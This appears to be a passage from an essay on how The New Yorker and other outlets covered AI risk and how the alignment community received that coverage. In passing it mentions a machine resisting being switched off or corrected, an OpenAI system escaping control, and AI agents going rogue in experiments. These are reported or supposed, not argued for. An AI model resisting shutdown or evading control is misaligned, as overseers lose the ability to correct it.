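The experiment shows that a few pages of warnings can shift some opinions within an hour, but not whether the shift lasts until the following week. Friend's readers, unlike the participants, were not paid to finish or tested afterwards, which limits the comparison. His article also includes the sceptics' replies, so it might move people less than three warnings in a row, or might reassure them. The result on wording is perhaps more useful to magazine writers, since it suggests that what an article says about AI matters more than whether it makes the machines sound human.

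### People and ideas

Members of the alignment community have said more in public about later *New Yorker* features than about Friend's. In 2023 the magazine published one on the singularity that explained alignment, the paperclip story and what it called the King Midas problem, in which a machine gives people exactly what they ask for, which turns out not to be what they wanted. *AI Alignment in The New Yorker*, a forum post about that feature, is by someone who had read the magazine long before she became interested in AI safety. She imagined coming across the feature as a philosophy student in New York and doubted that it would have changed her research interests much. "Or maybe it would," she added, and asked to hear from anyone who had such a story.

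She also noticed that the feature named a few people in the field, such as Stuart Russell, but didn't mention LessWrong, the forum where much of the community's discussion takes place, or any other source she would have looked up. This suggests that an article could matter without persuading anyone by itself. A curious reader might follow a name or a title to a book that persuades them. The article's influence would then be nearly invisible, because people would credit the book.

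Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" followed in 2024. One reader sympathetic to the movement found it "surprisingly good", honest, balanced and funny, and thought it made AI safety look good without taking a position. Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, was less happy and published a response. According to the same reader, Crowley was mostly concerned that Marantz had focused on the people he interviewed at the expense of their ideas.

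One could make the same complaint about any survey that presents a dispute through its leading figures. A reader who learns that Musk is frightened of AI and Zuckerberg isn't will probably choose between them based on what she knows of the two men, perhaps Musk's rockets and Zuckerberg's difficult hearings in Congress that spring. That doesn't help her judge whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off. Using one person to represent each side can also make the sides look further apart than they are, as it would with Bostrom and Etzioni, who differed mainly over when the work should start.

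Writing about the people in the debate can help general readers judge the evidence. Most can't check a forecast about machine learning themselves, so they need to know who has built such systems, who has money in them and who has changed their mind. A writer can also make an argument through a person, as Khatchadourian did in 2015 when he compared Bostrom's interest in doomsday with an insurance agent's. The complaint that people distract from the evidence is fair when biography replaces reasoning and a reader could finish the piece unable to explain why anybody expects a machine to resist correction. Friend has said that he likes to write about one person at the centre of things, so it is natural to ask whether his article has this fault, but a general preference doesn't show how he handled this subject.

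### The subject in 2026

By November 2026, general readers did not need a magazine to learn that the debate existed. In WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, an episode of *The New Yorker Radio Hour*, the magazine's editor, David Remnick, looks back on the year with the technology journalist Kevin Roose. According to the programme's description, AI seemed to dominate social, economic and political debate in 2026, and fears of job loss, economic collapse "and even human extinction were discussed constantly". This is a journalist's impression, not a measurement, but it would have been absurd to write in 2018. The page lists six recent *New Yorker* pieces for further reading, including Joshua Rothman's "Can A.I. 'Go Rogue'?" and "Will A.I. Still Take Our Jobs?"

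The Future of Life Institute's newsletters changed in a similar way. The one that listed Friend's article opened with nuclear weapons and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, and also had an item on Cape Town's water shortage. In the summer of 2026, they led with the Pope's encyclical on AI, the global governance of AI and an incident in which OpenAI lost control of a system.

The radio programme's list of the year's news is mostly events: a backlash against data centres that became an issue in the midterm elections, AI agents that went rogue in experiments, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Events on that scale would probably have brought the subject to general readers even if *The New Yorker* had never covered it.
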